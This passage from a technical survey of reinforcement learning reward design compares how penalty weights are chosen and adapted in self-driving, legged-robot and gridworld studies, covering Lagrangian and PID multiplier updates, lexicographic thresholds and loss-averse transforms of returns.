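A newer approach draws the weights at random for each simulated car and gives them to the policy as inputs. One policy then learns many driving styles, and the designer can choose the weights after training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) draws collision weights between 0 and 1 and comfort weights between 0 and 0.01, then tests the policy with every weight at its maximum. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) draws collision weights between 0 and 3. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) randomises the weights for each car during training and fixes them when the policy is used.

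In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let passengers adjust the weights on comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness, but keep the collision penalty in a fixed core reward. They tested the adjustable weights by running 20 episodes at each setting. For example, more weight on comfort reduced jerky movement, and more weight on speed made the car faster.

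Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a reward for completing the route, up to 100 points. A collision subtracts only 1 point but ends the episode, so the car loses whatever it could still have earned. They kept the penalty small so that the car wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. In nuPlan, however, episodes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and the cars drove aggressively because a collision would forfeit little remaining reward. The researchers therefore gave 60% of the total reward for surviving, spread evenly over the episode.

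The same two tests apply to these rewards. The table assumes an impact speed of 10 m/s and a trip that ends with the collision, and it omits small terms. For Sisask and colleagues, it also assumes a route with eight waypoints worth 0.25 each.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | None: the crash beats parking |
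| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 21% |
| Sisask and colleagues, highest weight | −1 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 43% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, highest weight | −4 | 0 | 1 | 80% |

Four of the five rewards pass the first test. The last two pass because they give almost no reward until the car reaches its goal, and the nuPlan reward passes because a parked car collects the whole survival bonus. But even under the strictest reward, a crash on one trip in five would be acceptable. Lower weights are more lenient. At half the maximum weight, a crash and a parked car earn the same total under the reward of Sisask and colleagues.

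A car trained with a low break-even rate can still learn to crash rarely, since a safe trip earns more reward than one with a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents reached 99.8% of their goals in new scenes and collided in about 0.4% of cases, far below the 43% collision rate at which driving breaks even. The Gigaflow policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), whose reward design Sisask and colleagues followed, averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

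The weight matters more when safety and progress conflict. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, and a car can keep driving after it collides. A manoeuvre that raises the chance of arriving in time by 3 percentage points therefore increases the expected reward as long as it raises the chance of a collision by less than 4 points. The trained agents still crashed about once every 30 minutes, which the researchers describe as well below human ability. The researchers built the agents to populate simulations, where that rate may be tolerable, but a designer of real cars would need a much larger penalty.

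Neither test can reveal a fault in a case the designer didn't think to include. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. This detour accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected. A higher weight on that penalty would have made the detour more attractive.

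Researchers have changed their reward designs more than their methods for checking them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and considered some of those impractical in complex traffic. In the newer studies described here, researchers mostly judge their weights by how the trained car drives. The parked-car comparison needs only three returns, so designers could easily report it alongside the driving results.

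## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

A penalty weight that suits a trained agent can stop an untrained one from learning the task. One response is to change the weight during training. The designer can plan the changes in advance or let the training algorithm adjust the weight based on the safety costs it measures.

### Schedules

In the undiscounted 100-step task with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ receives an average of $10p-100\lambda$ per attempt, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Attempts are worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is below $0.1p$, a limit that rises as the agent improves.

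A schedule based on time alone, like the linear one in attainable utility preservation, can raise the penalty weight faster than the agent improves. If λ rises linearly from 0 to 0.05 over a million steps, it reaches 0.02 at step 400,000. At that weight, attempting the task has a positive expected return only if more than 20% of attempts succeed, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time does better by giving up. Tying the weight to the measured success rate $p$ avoids this. With $\lambda=0.05p$, the expected return of an attempt is $5p$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above zero, and the weight still approaches 0.05 as the agent becomes reliable.

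A weight can also start high and come down. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues suggest either raising λ gradually from 0 until the policy is safe, or lowering it from a large value if the policy is too cautious. One of their algorithms multiplies λ by 0.95 if the highest total cost in the last few episodes is within the limit, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. About 14 reductions halve λ. Since this step never raises λ, the starting value has to be large enough.

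With a planned schedule, the designer still has to choose where the weight ends up, and the final weight determines which policy is best.

### The Lagrangian method

In the Lagrangian method the designer chooses a cost budget $d$ instead of a weight. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to estimate $J_c$.
2. Compare $J_c$ with $d$.
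3. Set λ to $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(J_c-d))$, where η is a small step size.
4. Update the policy to earn more of the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$.

The maximum in step 3 keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and can take either the straight route through the crowd (cost 10.8) or the wall route (cost 2.2). The straight route has the higher penalised return when λ is below 0.173, and the wall route does when λ is above 0.173. In the table, λ starts at 0, η is 0.02, and the robot is assumed to find the best route for the current weight before each update.

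| Update | λ before | Best route | $J_c-d$ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Straight | +5.8 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.116 | Straight | +5.8 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.232 | Wall | −2.8 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.176 | Wall | −2.8 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.120 | Straight | +5.8 | 0.236 |
| 6 | 0.236 | Wall | −2.8 | 0.180 |

The algorithm finds roughly the right weight within three updates, without any guess from the designer. But the weight doesn't settle, and the robot keeps making about one trip through the crowd for every two along the wall. The safety penalty averages close to the budget over these trips, although no single route has a penalty near 5. A smaller η would make λ swing less, but the robot would still switch between the same two routes.

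*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) presents a version for neural networks. The value estimates change fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty weight λ slowest, which gives each part time to adjust to the slower ones.

The ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reproduction of an experiment in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward while keeping its average motor torque under a limit. When the penalty weight was fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and stayed where it was, but with a learned weight it walked within the limit.

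The reproduction also illustrates why a budget is easier to state than a weight. In the original experiment, a fixed weight of 0.1 was so high that the robot earned a reward of −0.4 and used an average torque of 0.14. The reproduction differed in details such as learning rates and how often it updated its networks, and a weight of 1.0 still allowed a reward of about 1,500 and a torque of 0.39. A designer would have to search for a new weight for the second system, but a torque limit means the same thing in both.

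### Why the weight overshoots

Real training changes the policy a little at a time, which adds a delay that the table leaves out. Let $x$ be the excess cost $J_c-d$, and let $\lambda^*$ be the weight at which the cost would stay constant. In a simple model, the cost falls at a rate proportional to $\lambda-\lambda^*$, and the weight rises at a rate proportional to $x$:

$$\dot x=-k(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot x=-k\eta\,x.$$

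This is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget. By then λ is too high, so the cost keeps falling and the agent becomes needlessly cautious. The cost is lowest when λ has come back down to $\lambda^*$, and then it climbs back past the budget.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same pattern when training a simulated four-legged robot, with cost and weight a quarter of a cycle apart. Control engineers know this as a fault of badly tuned integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues therefore used a standard engineering remedy, PID control, which adds two terms:

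$$\lambda=\max\Bigl(0,\;K_P\,x+K_I\sum x+K_D\,\Delta x\Bigr).$$

The proportional term, $K_P x$, responds to the current excess. With $K_P$ = 0.05, an excess of 5.8 immediately adds 0.29 to the weight, and the addition disappears when the excess does. In the spring model this term acts as friction, so the swings die out. The derivative term, $K_D\Delta x$, responds to the change in cost since the last update and can raise the weight before the cost reaches the budget. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability.

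They reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, but later comparisons are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In the results Yu and colleagues list for the HASARD games, however, PID control earned more reward than the ordinary method in all 18 combinations of game and difficulty. It met the budget in nine of them, compared with three for the ordinary method, and never exceeded it by more than 5%.

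### CSPO and Structural Dual Adaptation

Two methods from 2026 also make the penalty respond faster. *CSPO* adds an immediate correction to the multiplier when the policy is over budget:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla J_c$ measures how sharply the cost changes when training adjusts the policy's parameters. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess cost that the correction is meant to remove in one step. If a small adjustment changes the cost a lot, a strong correction would overshoot. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 10, the correction adds 0.75 to the weight when the gradient has length 2, but only 0.12 when it has length 5. The correction is zero when the policy is within budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

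The researchers tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25. The table gives the return and cost for five of them.

| Task (return / cost) | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,008 / 15.5 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
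| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CSPO stayed within budget on all nine tasks, and the ordinary method did so on five. The largest gain was on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but the ordinary method's results there varied widely across five training runs. On HalfCheetah, CSPO did worse than PID control and left over a third of its budget unused. PID control did well at running and badly at navigation, which suggests that its settings have to be tuned for each kind of task. CSPO needs some tuning too, since the researchers used α = 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. They note that the correction becomes less reliable when costs are rare or change abruptly, because the gradient is then hard to estimate.

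Yu and colleagues started from a different problem. For a fixed policy, the quantity that the multiplier should minimise is $\lambda(d-J_c)$, a straight line in λ. The exact answer is therefore zero when the policy is under budget and the highest allowed weight when it is over, with nothing in between. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, replaces this switch with a smooth response. Between zero and an upper limit of 10, the weight satisfies

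$$\lambda=\beta\,\bigl(J_c+m(\lambda)-d\bigr),$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is another average of the episode costs, one that counts episodes with a high penalised return more heavily. If every episode had the same cost $c$, this would reduce to $\lambda=\beta(2c-d)$. With their default β of 0.1 and a budget of 25, the weight would be zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rise to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the budget itself. The agent starts paying for costs well before it has spent its allowance.

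On two simulated walking robots, the share of training updates with the cost over budget fell from 38.7% to 6.7% (Ant) and from 41.7% to 13.0% (Walker2d), compared with an ordinary Lagrangian method. The average overshoot fell by 94.4% on Ant and 71.3% on Walker2d. Reward was almost unchanged on Ant and rose by 6% on Walker2d. The weight moved at least ten times as much per update as it did with the ordinary method, so a steadier cost doesn't require a steadier weight. Starting early explains only part of the gain, since a variant that aimed at half the budget was still over the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

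In HASARD, this method was the only one tested that met the budget in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also earned the most reward of the methods that met the budget. In the easiest version of Armament Burden, it earned 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID control. But an agent with no penalty earned only 9.7 there, and a mild fixed penalty gave 16.4 in HASARD's own sweep, so the penalty seems to help with the task itself in that game. Yu and colleagues also compared new training runs with archived ones, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

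Penalising early may lead the agent to leave useful budget unused. In Armament Burden, it used 12.8 out of a budget of 50. Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches the exact constrained optimum if β matches the optimal multiplier in a particular way, but a designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance.

### Robots that walk and run

Designers of legged robots often combine ten or more reward terms, most of them penalties, and may spend months adjusting the weights. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) keeps three reward terms (following the commanded speed, low torque and smooth movement) and turns the rest into 11 constraints, including joint limits, body contact, foot slippage and the timing of footsteps. Many of the limits come straight from the robot's specification file or have physical units, so a designer who wants the feet to rise at least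 10 cm can enter that number.

The same setup trained seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Kim and colleagues adjusted some limits to each robot's size and shape, but changed only one reward weight, the one on torque. That weight varied thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.03, even after a correction for the robot's mass. They also trained a controller for one robot using 12 carefully weighted reward terms. When they used the same weights to train a robot twice as heavy, it walked poorly. The constraints still took some tuning, and Kim and colleagues used training logs to set the limits on foot slippage and on bouncing and rocking of the body.

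Their algorithm has no explicit multiplier. For each constraint, it adds $\log(d-J_c)/t$ to the objective, a term that falls steeply as the cost approaches its limit. Its slope acts as a penalty weight of

$$\frac{1}{t\,(d-J_c)}.$$

With $t$ = 100, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.01 below. Constraints therefore have almost no effect when their costs are far below their limits. The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, which is usually the case for an untrained robot. The algorithm temporarily raises the limit to just above the current cost and lowers it again as the robot improves.

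A designer may want a robot to save energy only if it performs the task just as well. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, by Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, therefore puts the multiplier on the task reward. Its method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), trains two policies. The reference policy maximises task reward alone. The main policy maximises $\alpha J_r-F$, where $J_r$ is task reward and $F$ is energy use, and $\alpha$ rises whenever the main policy earns less task reward than the reference policy. If the robot saves energy by standing still, it earns less task reward than the reference policy, so $\alpha$ rises and pushes it to move again.

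In simulation, a four-legged robot trained with EIPO reached 2.86 m/s, compared with 1.37 to 1.64 m/s with fixed energy weights and 2.12 m/s with no energy penalty. The unpenalised robot was also free to run at 2.86 m/s, so the energy term must have helped training find a better gait. A real robot reached about 2.5 m/s with EIPO and 1.5 m/s with a fixed weight. Mahankali and colleagues considered the unpenalised policy too dangerous to run on hardware. EIPO doesn't cap the accumulated penalty, so it isn't suitable for enforcing a safety limit. An agent penalised at every step can gain by ending the episode early, so the researchers added a bonus for each step the robot survived.

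ROGER (Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation), the method of Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, aims to keep a robot safe even while it is learning. It changes the ratio of reward to penalty at every time step. For penalties $R_i$ with thresholds $\tau_i$, it calculates

$$\Delta=\min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i (R_i/\tau_i)^2\Bigr),$$

multiplies the task reward by $1-\Delta$, and divides the remaining weight Δ among the penalties in proportion to $(R_i/\tau_i)^2$. Each $R_i$ is an estimate from recent episodes with a margin for random variation.

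Suppose the limit on both sideways and forward tilt is 0.2 radians, and the estimates are 0.10 and 0.06. The squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.09. These are the weights of the two penalties, which leaves a weight of 0.66 for the task reward. If either estimate reaches 0.2, the task reward has zero weight until the robot steadies itself. An ordinary multiplier might need many updates to become large enough to have the same effect.

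In simulation, a 60-kg robot broke a tilt limit once in 50,000 training steps. With a carefully tuned fixed penalty, the robot was nearly as safe, with three violations in 25,000 steps, but it walked at about 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6. The paper calls this difference in speed a 50% improvement, but by its own figures the speed doubled. With an ordinary Lagrangian update, the robot tilted by up to about 20 degrees. A real 60-kg robot then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without falling, in each of five trials.

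ROGER assumes that the best behaviour has almost no penalty and that small changes in the policy have small effects. These assumptions are reasonable for tilt on a four-legged robot. A simulated one-legged hopper is more sensitive to such changes, and ROGER reduced its torque and tilt but didn't reliably prevent falls.

### Limits of any penalty weight

Even with the ideal penalty weight, an agent may exceed its risk limit. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay in a safe state, which earns no reward, or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its task return and its risk are both 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1.

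A failure penalty of 10 arrives one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.1. The penalised return is then $0.1\theta-0.1\theta=0$ for every policy.

| Probability of the risky action | Task return | Risk | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Only the first two policies meet the limit, but training doesn't favor them. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the best policy always takes the risk at a penalty of 9 and never takes it at 11. The threshold theorem avoids this problem only because it sets the allowed risk to zero.

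The optimal policy is random because the penalty budget falls between the penalties for the two actions. Without a constraint, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal, and randomising between actions can be optimal only if they are tied. A penalty weight can create that tie, but it doesn't determine how often the agent should choose each action.

An example from Jiang and colleagues has the same difficulty. An agent chooses between two routes with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The expected cost must not exceed 4, and each route must have a probability of at least 10%. The best policy takes the costly routes half the time and earns 5.5. But below a weight of 2.5 the agent takes them 90% of the time, at an expected cost of 4.8, and above it only 20% of the time, for a reward of 4. Jiang and colleagues penalise only the routes whose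 own cost exceeds the limit, which brings the switch down to a weight of 1 but produces the same policy. (They give its expected cost as 3.8, although their route costs imply 3.4.)

These examples may seem to contradict a well-known result, that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. For any weight, define

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\,\bigl[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr].$$

This is never less than the best task return within the budget, because a policy that meets the budget loses nothing from the second term. A zero duality gap means the two are equal at the best weight. For the delivery robot, $D$ is 8.2 at λ = 0 and 8.1 at λ = 0.5, and its minimum is 7.2 at λ = 0.173. The best mixture of routes within the budget also returns 7.2.

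The ideal weight therefore gives the best return achievable within the budget, and the policy that achieves it is among those that maximise the penalised return. But other policies that exceed the budget may also maximise it, as "always straight" does here. The result also depends on allowing randomisation. If the robot has to choose either the straight or the wall route, the best return within the budget is 6.7, half a point below $D$.

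*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From a site it can stay or return to base, and from the base it has to go to one of the sites. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

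Suppose a step at the base is worth 1, and the designer chooses what a step at each site is worth. If both sites are worth less than 1, the robot shuttles back and forth and spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If either is worth more than 1, it goes to the more valuable site and stays there. If both are worth 1, every policy has the same return. No choice of weights reliably produces the right behaviour, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts them doesn't converge to it either.

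Their solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. They include the multipliers in the state, so the policy learns how to behave for any values of them. When the robot is deployed, the multipliers start at zero, and the robot updates them at regular intervals with the usual rule. If it neglects a site, that site's multiplier rises until the robot goes there. The delivery robot would likewise keep alternating between routes as in the table, and its average cost would settle at the budget.

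Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, provided that some policy meets them all by some margin. The average task reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. A smaller step size $\eta$ therefore gives a better long-run guarantee, but the multipliers take longer to respond.

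The guarantee doesn't cover individual trips. On about a third of them, the delivery robot still goes through the crowd and incurs more than twice the budgeted cost. To limit the cost of every trip, the policy must take into account how much of the budget has already been used. *Saute RL* adds that information to the state and, in theory, sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* had an average cost of 0.22, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary Lagrangian method, and its task score was only slightly lower (2.81 versus 2.91). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a potential difference, which stays bounded and telescopes over time, but its guarantees are for long-run averages.

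## Transforming the objective so that losses count for more

A Lagrangian multiplier changes the weight on cost, but at any given moment the hundredth unit counts as much as the first. Designers can make larger losses count for more by transforming the task return and the cost before combining them. One method ignores cost up to a threshold, beyond which no amount of task reward can make up for further cost. Another uses a curve on which large losses count for much more than small ones. Both methods usually use a safety return, which is the negative of the total cost, so that higher values are better for both task and safety returns.

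### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Lexicographic ordering compares policies on safety first and uses task reward only to break ties. Under a strict ordering, the delivery robot never leaves the depot, because every delivery in the table incurs some safety penalty and staying put incurs none.

A threshold prevents this by treating all sufficiently safe policies as tied. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the ordering for any number of objectives. With a safety return $S$, a task return $R$ and a safety threshold τ, policy A is better than policy B if

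$$\min(S_A,\tau)>\min(S_B,\tau),\quad\text{or if these are equal and}\quad R_A>R_B.$$

With τ = −5, the wall route (cost 2.2) and the depot (cost 0) tie on safety, so the robot takes the wall route for its task return of 6.7. If the 35-second route with a cost of 5 and a task return of 7.0 is available, the robot takes that one, although no penalty weight would make the robot choose it.

Costs within the threshold don't reduce the score, so they can't outweigh the task reward. Even a task reward of 0.1 would be enough to make the robot move. But long jobs can still exceed the threshold. At an undiscounted cost of 0.1 per step and τ = −5, an acceptable job can last at most 50 steps, however large the task reward is. If no useful policy meets the threshold, the agent chooses the safest policy, which is often to do nothing.

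The usual learning algorithm applies the rule one action at a time. It learns a Q-value for each objective, which estimates the return from taking an action and acting well afterwards. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method, which clips every Q-value except the last objective's to min(τ, Q). The agent then picks the action with the highest task value among those with the highest clipped safety value.

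This method applies the threshold to the return still to come from each state, not to the return for the whole episode. Tercan and Prabhu show how that can fail in a maze where reaching the goal has priority over avoiding bad squares. If the threshold equals the goal reward, discounting puts the value of every move except the last below it, so the agent heads for the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal.

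Their own algorithm trains the policy directly. It improves the first objective that is below its threshold and adjusts each update to protect the objectives already met. In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first, 7 of 10 training runs found policies that succeeded 90% of the time. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 runs found such policies.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. However, Tercan and Prabhu point out that these algorithms need a strict or nearly strict ordering of objectives. With a running penalty, such an ordering would keep the delivery robot in the depot.

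### Curves that magnify losses

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. It transforms each return separately and adds the results.

Smith and colleagues want the agent to be loss-averse, meaning it tries harder to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain, as people often do. If each objective stands for a different moral view, any of which could be right, a cautious agent should avoid doing very badly on any of them. A strict version of this idea, called maximin, judges each option by its worst objective. But the researchers argue that with dozens of objectives, almost any action would score badly on at least one, so inaction would usually score best. They intend their curves as a compromise between maximin and a plain sum.

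| Function | Transform of a return $x$ |
|---|---|
| MORE (multi-objective reward exponential) | $-e^{-x}$ |
| SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) | $\ln(x+1)$ if $x>0$, otherwise $1-e^{-x}$ |
| SEBA (squared error based alignment) | $x$ for the task return, $-x^2$ for the safety return |

MORE is an earlier function by another researcher, Rolf. SEBA assumes that the safety return is never positive.

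Suppose a policy has a task return of 50 and a safety return of −5. The plain sum is 45, so the task is worth doing. SFELLA gives

$$\ln 51+1-e^{5}\approx 3.9-147.4\approx -143,$$

so doing nothing, which scores 0, is much better. If the designer measures the same harm in units ten times as large, the safety return becomes −0.5. SFELLA then gives about +3.3, and the agent does the task.

The transform therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a scale, and it may even add a second choice. In a plain sum, only the ratio between task reward and penalty affects the best policy. Under SFELLA, their absolute sizes matter too. A task return of 5 with a safety return of −0.5 scores +1.1, but multiplying both by ten gives the −143 above. Smith and colleagues include a scale factor for each objective in their formulas, but they left these factors at 1 in their experiments.

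The next table gives the task return needed to make up for a safety loss, compared with doing nothing.

| Safety return | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | Impossible |
| −2 | 2 | 4 | 594 | Impossible |
| −3 | 3 | 9 | 190 million | Impossible |
| −5 | 5 | 25 | 10⁶⁴ | Impossible |

MORE levels off for gains, so task return can add at most 1 to the score, and any safety loss above 0.69 outweighs it. SFELLA has no such limit, but in practice it rules out losses above about 3. Both curves act like soft thresholds, and the designer sets where they fall by choosing how much harm counts as one unit.

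These curves stop an agent from accepting a large harm in exchange for a large task reward, which is the opposite of the inaction problem, but they also make accumulated penalties count for more. For example, if a job earns a total reward of 50 and each step incurs a penalty of 0.1, then without discounting the longest job worth doing is 500 steps under a plain sum, 70 under SEBA, 15 under SFELLA and 6 under MORE.

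### Steps, totals and averages

Smith and colleagues note that the designer can either transform the reward at each step and add up the results, or add up the rewards first and transform the total. A total safety loss of 5 shows how much the order matters for SFELLA.

| How the loss arises | Each step transformed | Total transformed |
|---|---|---|
| One step of −5 | −147 | −147 |
| Five steps of −1 | −8.6 | −147 |
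| Fifty steps of −0.1 | −5.3 | −147 |

Transforming each step's cost magnifies severe steps but not long runs of mild ones. A constant cost of $c$ per step becomes $e^c-1$, so the penalties still add up as before, at a slightly different weight. Transforming the total penalizes fifty mild steps as heavily as one severe step with the same total cost.

Neither transforming the total safety return nor transforming each step separately is always harsher. If the return rises by 5 and then falls by 5, the total is zero and its transform is also zero, but the transforms of the two steps add up to −146.

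Transforming each step's reward can also create an inaction problem. A single reward of 50 at the end shrinks to 3.9, but fifty rewards of 1 shrink only to a total of 34.7. Suppose a task gives a reward of 50 at the end and has ten steps with a safety reward of −0.5 each. The plain sum is 45, but the transformed rewards add up to −2.6, because the curve shrinks the one large reward and slightly enlarges each small penalty.

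When outcomes vary by chance, the designer has to decide whether to transform the average return or the return of each episode. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) recommend transforming the average return for a logistics company that cares about its average performance, and transforming each episode's return for medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own outcome.

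Suppose the task return is always 50 and the safety return is −5 on one trip in ten and 0 on the rest. The average safety return is −0.5, and transforming the averages gives +3.3, as before. Transforming each trip's returns before averaging gives 3.9 − 14.7 = −10.8. An agent that transforms the averages does the task, while one that transforms each trip's returns to protect the people on that trip stays put.

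Q-learning stores average returns, so applying a curve to Q-values scores the average return, even if the designer wanted the agent to maximize the average score. Vamplew and colleagues tested this with three returns and a score equal to twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action gave (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both score 9. The average of these outcomes, (7, −3, −3), scores only 5, so the agent preferred an action that always gave (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one training run ended with the worse action.

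### Why the agent may need to know its past rewards

Q-learning works backwards from later steps to earlier ones. For a sum of rewards,

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The formula leaves out past rewards, which don't affect the best action under a weighted sum. When a curve $f$ is applied to the total, past rewards can affect the best action, since $f(\text{past}+\text{future})$ is not generally $f(\text{past})+f(\text{future})$.

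For example, a robot might reach a junction where a quick path earns a reward of 20 and a penalty of 1, while a slow path earns a reward of 2 and no penalty. If the robot has no penalties so far, the SFELLA score is 1.3 for the quick path and 1.1 for the slow one. If it has already accumulated a penalty of 2, the scores are −16.0 and −5.3, so the slow path is better. A policy based only on the robot's surroundings can't make the right choice in both cases.

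The standard remedy is to add the accumulated rewards to the state. Step-by-step learning then works again if the agent receives the change in the transformed total at each step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the transformed final total. For example, five steps of −1 under SFELLA give penalties of 1.7, 4.7, 12.7, 34.5 and 93.8, which sum to 147.

The growing penalties may lead an agent to abandon a task it has nearly finished. After an accumulated cost of 3, the next unit of cost adds a penalty of 34.5, whereas with a fixed penalty weight every unit would add the same penalty.

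When rewards are discounted, Vamplew and colleagues also add the time step to the state. This is because an agent can reach the same place with the same accumulated reward at different times, and its future rewards are then discounted by different amounts.

The extra information is unnecessary if the agent always reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward, as in a task that gives reward only at the end or one with an undiscounted potential-based penalty.

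*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that an agent that bases its choices on accumulated reward has to keep measuring reward after training ends, while an ordinary agent does not. A robot whose rewards were measured with motion-capture cameras or thermal sensors during training might therefore need the same equipment wherever it works.

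They suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but warn against adding it only after the agent has been trained. In their example, the score is the lower of two returns. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent can then add 4 to either return. If the agent can see the first reward, it always scores 4. A reward model would predict the average, (2, 2), so the agent would have to guess which return to raise and would score 2 on average. The agent would then do better on another path that always gives (3, 3), but it learns this only if it trains with the predicted rewards.

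### Gridworld experiments

Smith and colleagues compared their curves with the threshold method and a plain sum in four small gridworlds. The agent received a task reward and a separate safety reward. The researchers graded it on a hidden score, the task return minus points for lasting damage.

- **BreakableBottles:** The agent has to deliver two bottles in the corridor task described earlier. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square. A bottle left on the ground subtracts 50 points.
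- **UnbreakableBottles:** The layout is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and each wall it ends up touching subtracts 25 points.
- **Doors:** Going through the doors takes 6 moves, or 8 if the agent closes them behind it. Walking around takes 10. Each door left open subtracts 10 points.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 test episodes. The researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. They used the original rewards, then multiplied either the task reward or the safety reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100.

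They describe the safety reward both as −1 whenever something is out of place, such as a bottle on the ground, and as a potential difference. The second description is probably correct, because *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, the source of the gridworlds, uses a potential-based reward, and so does MO-Gymnasium's version of the bottle problems.

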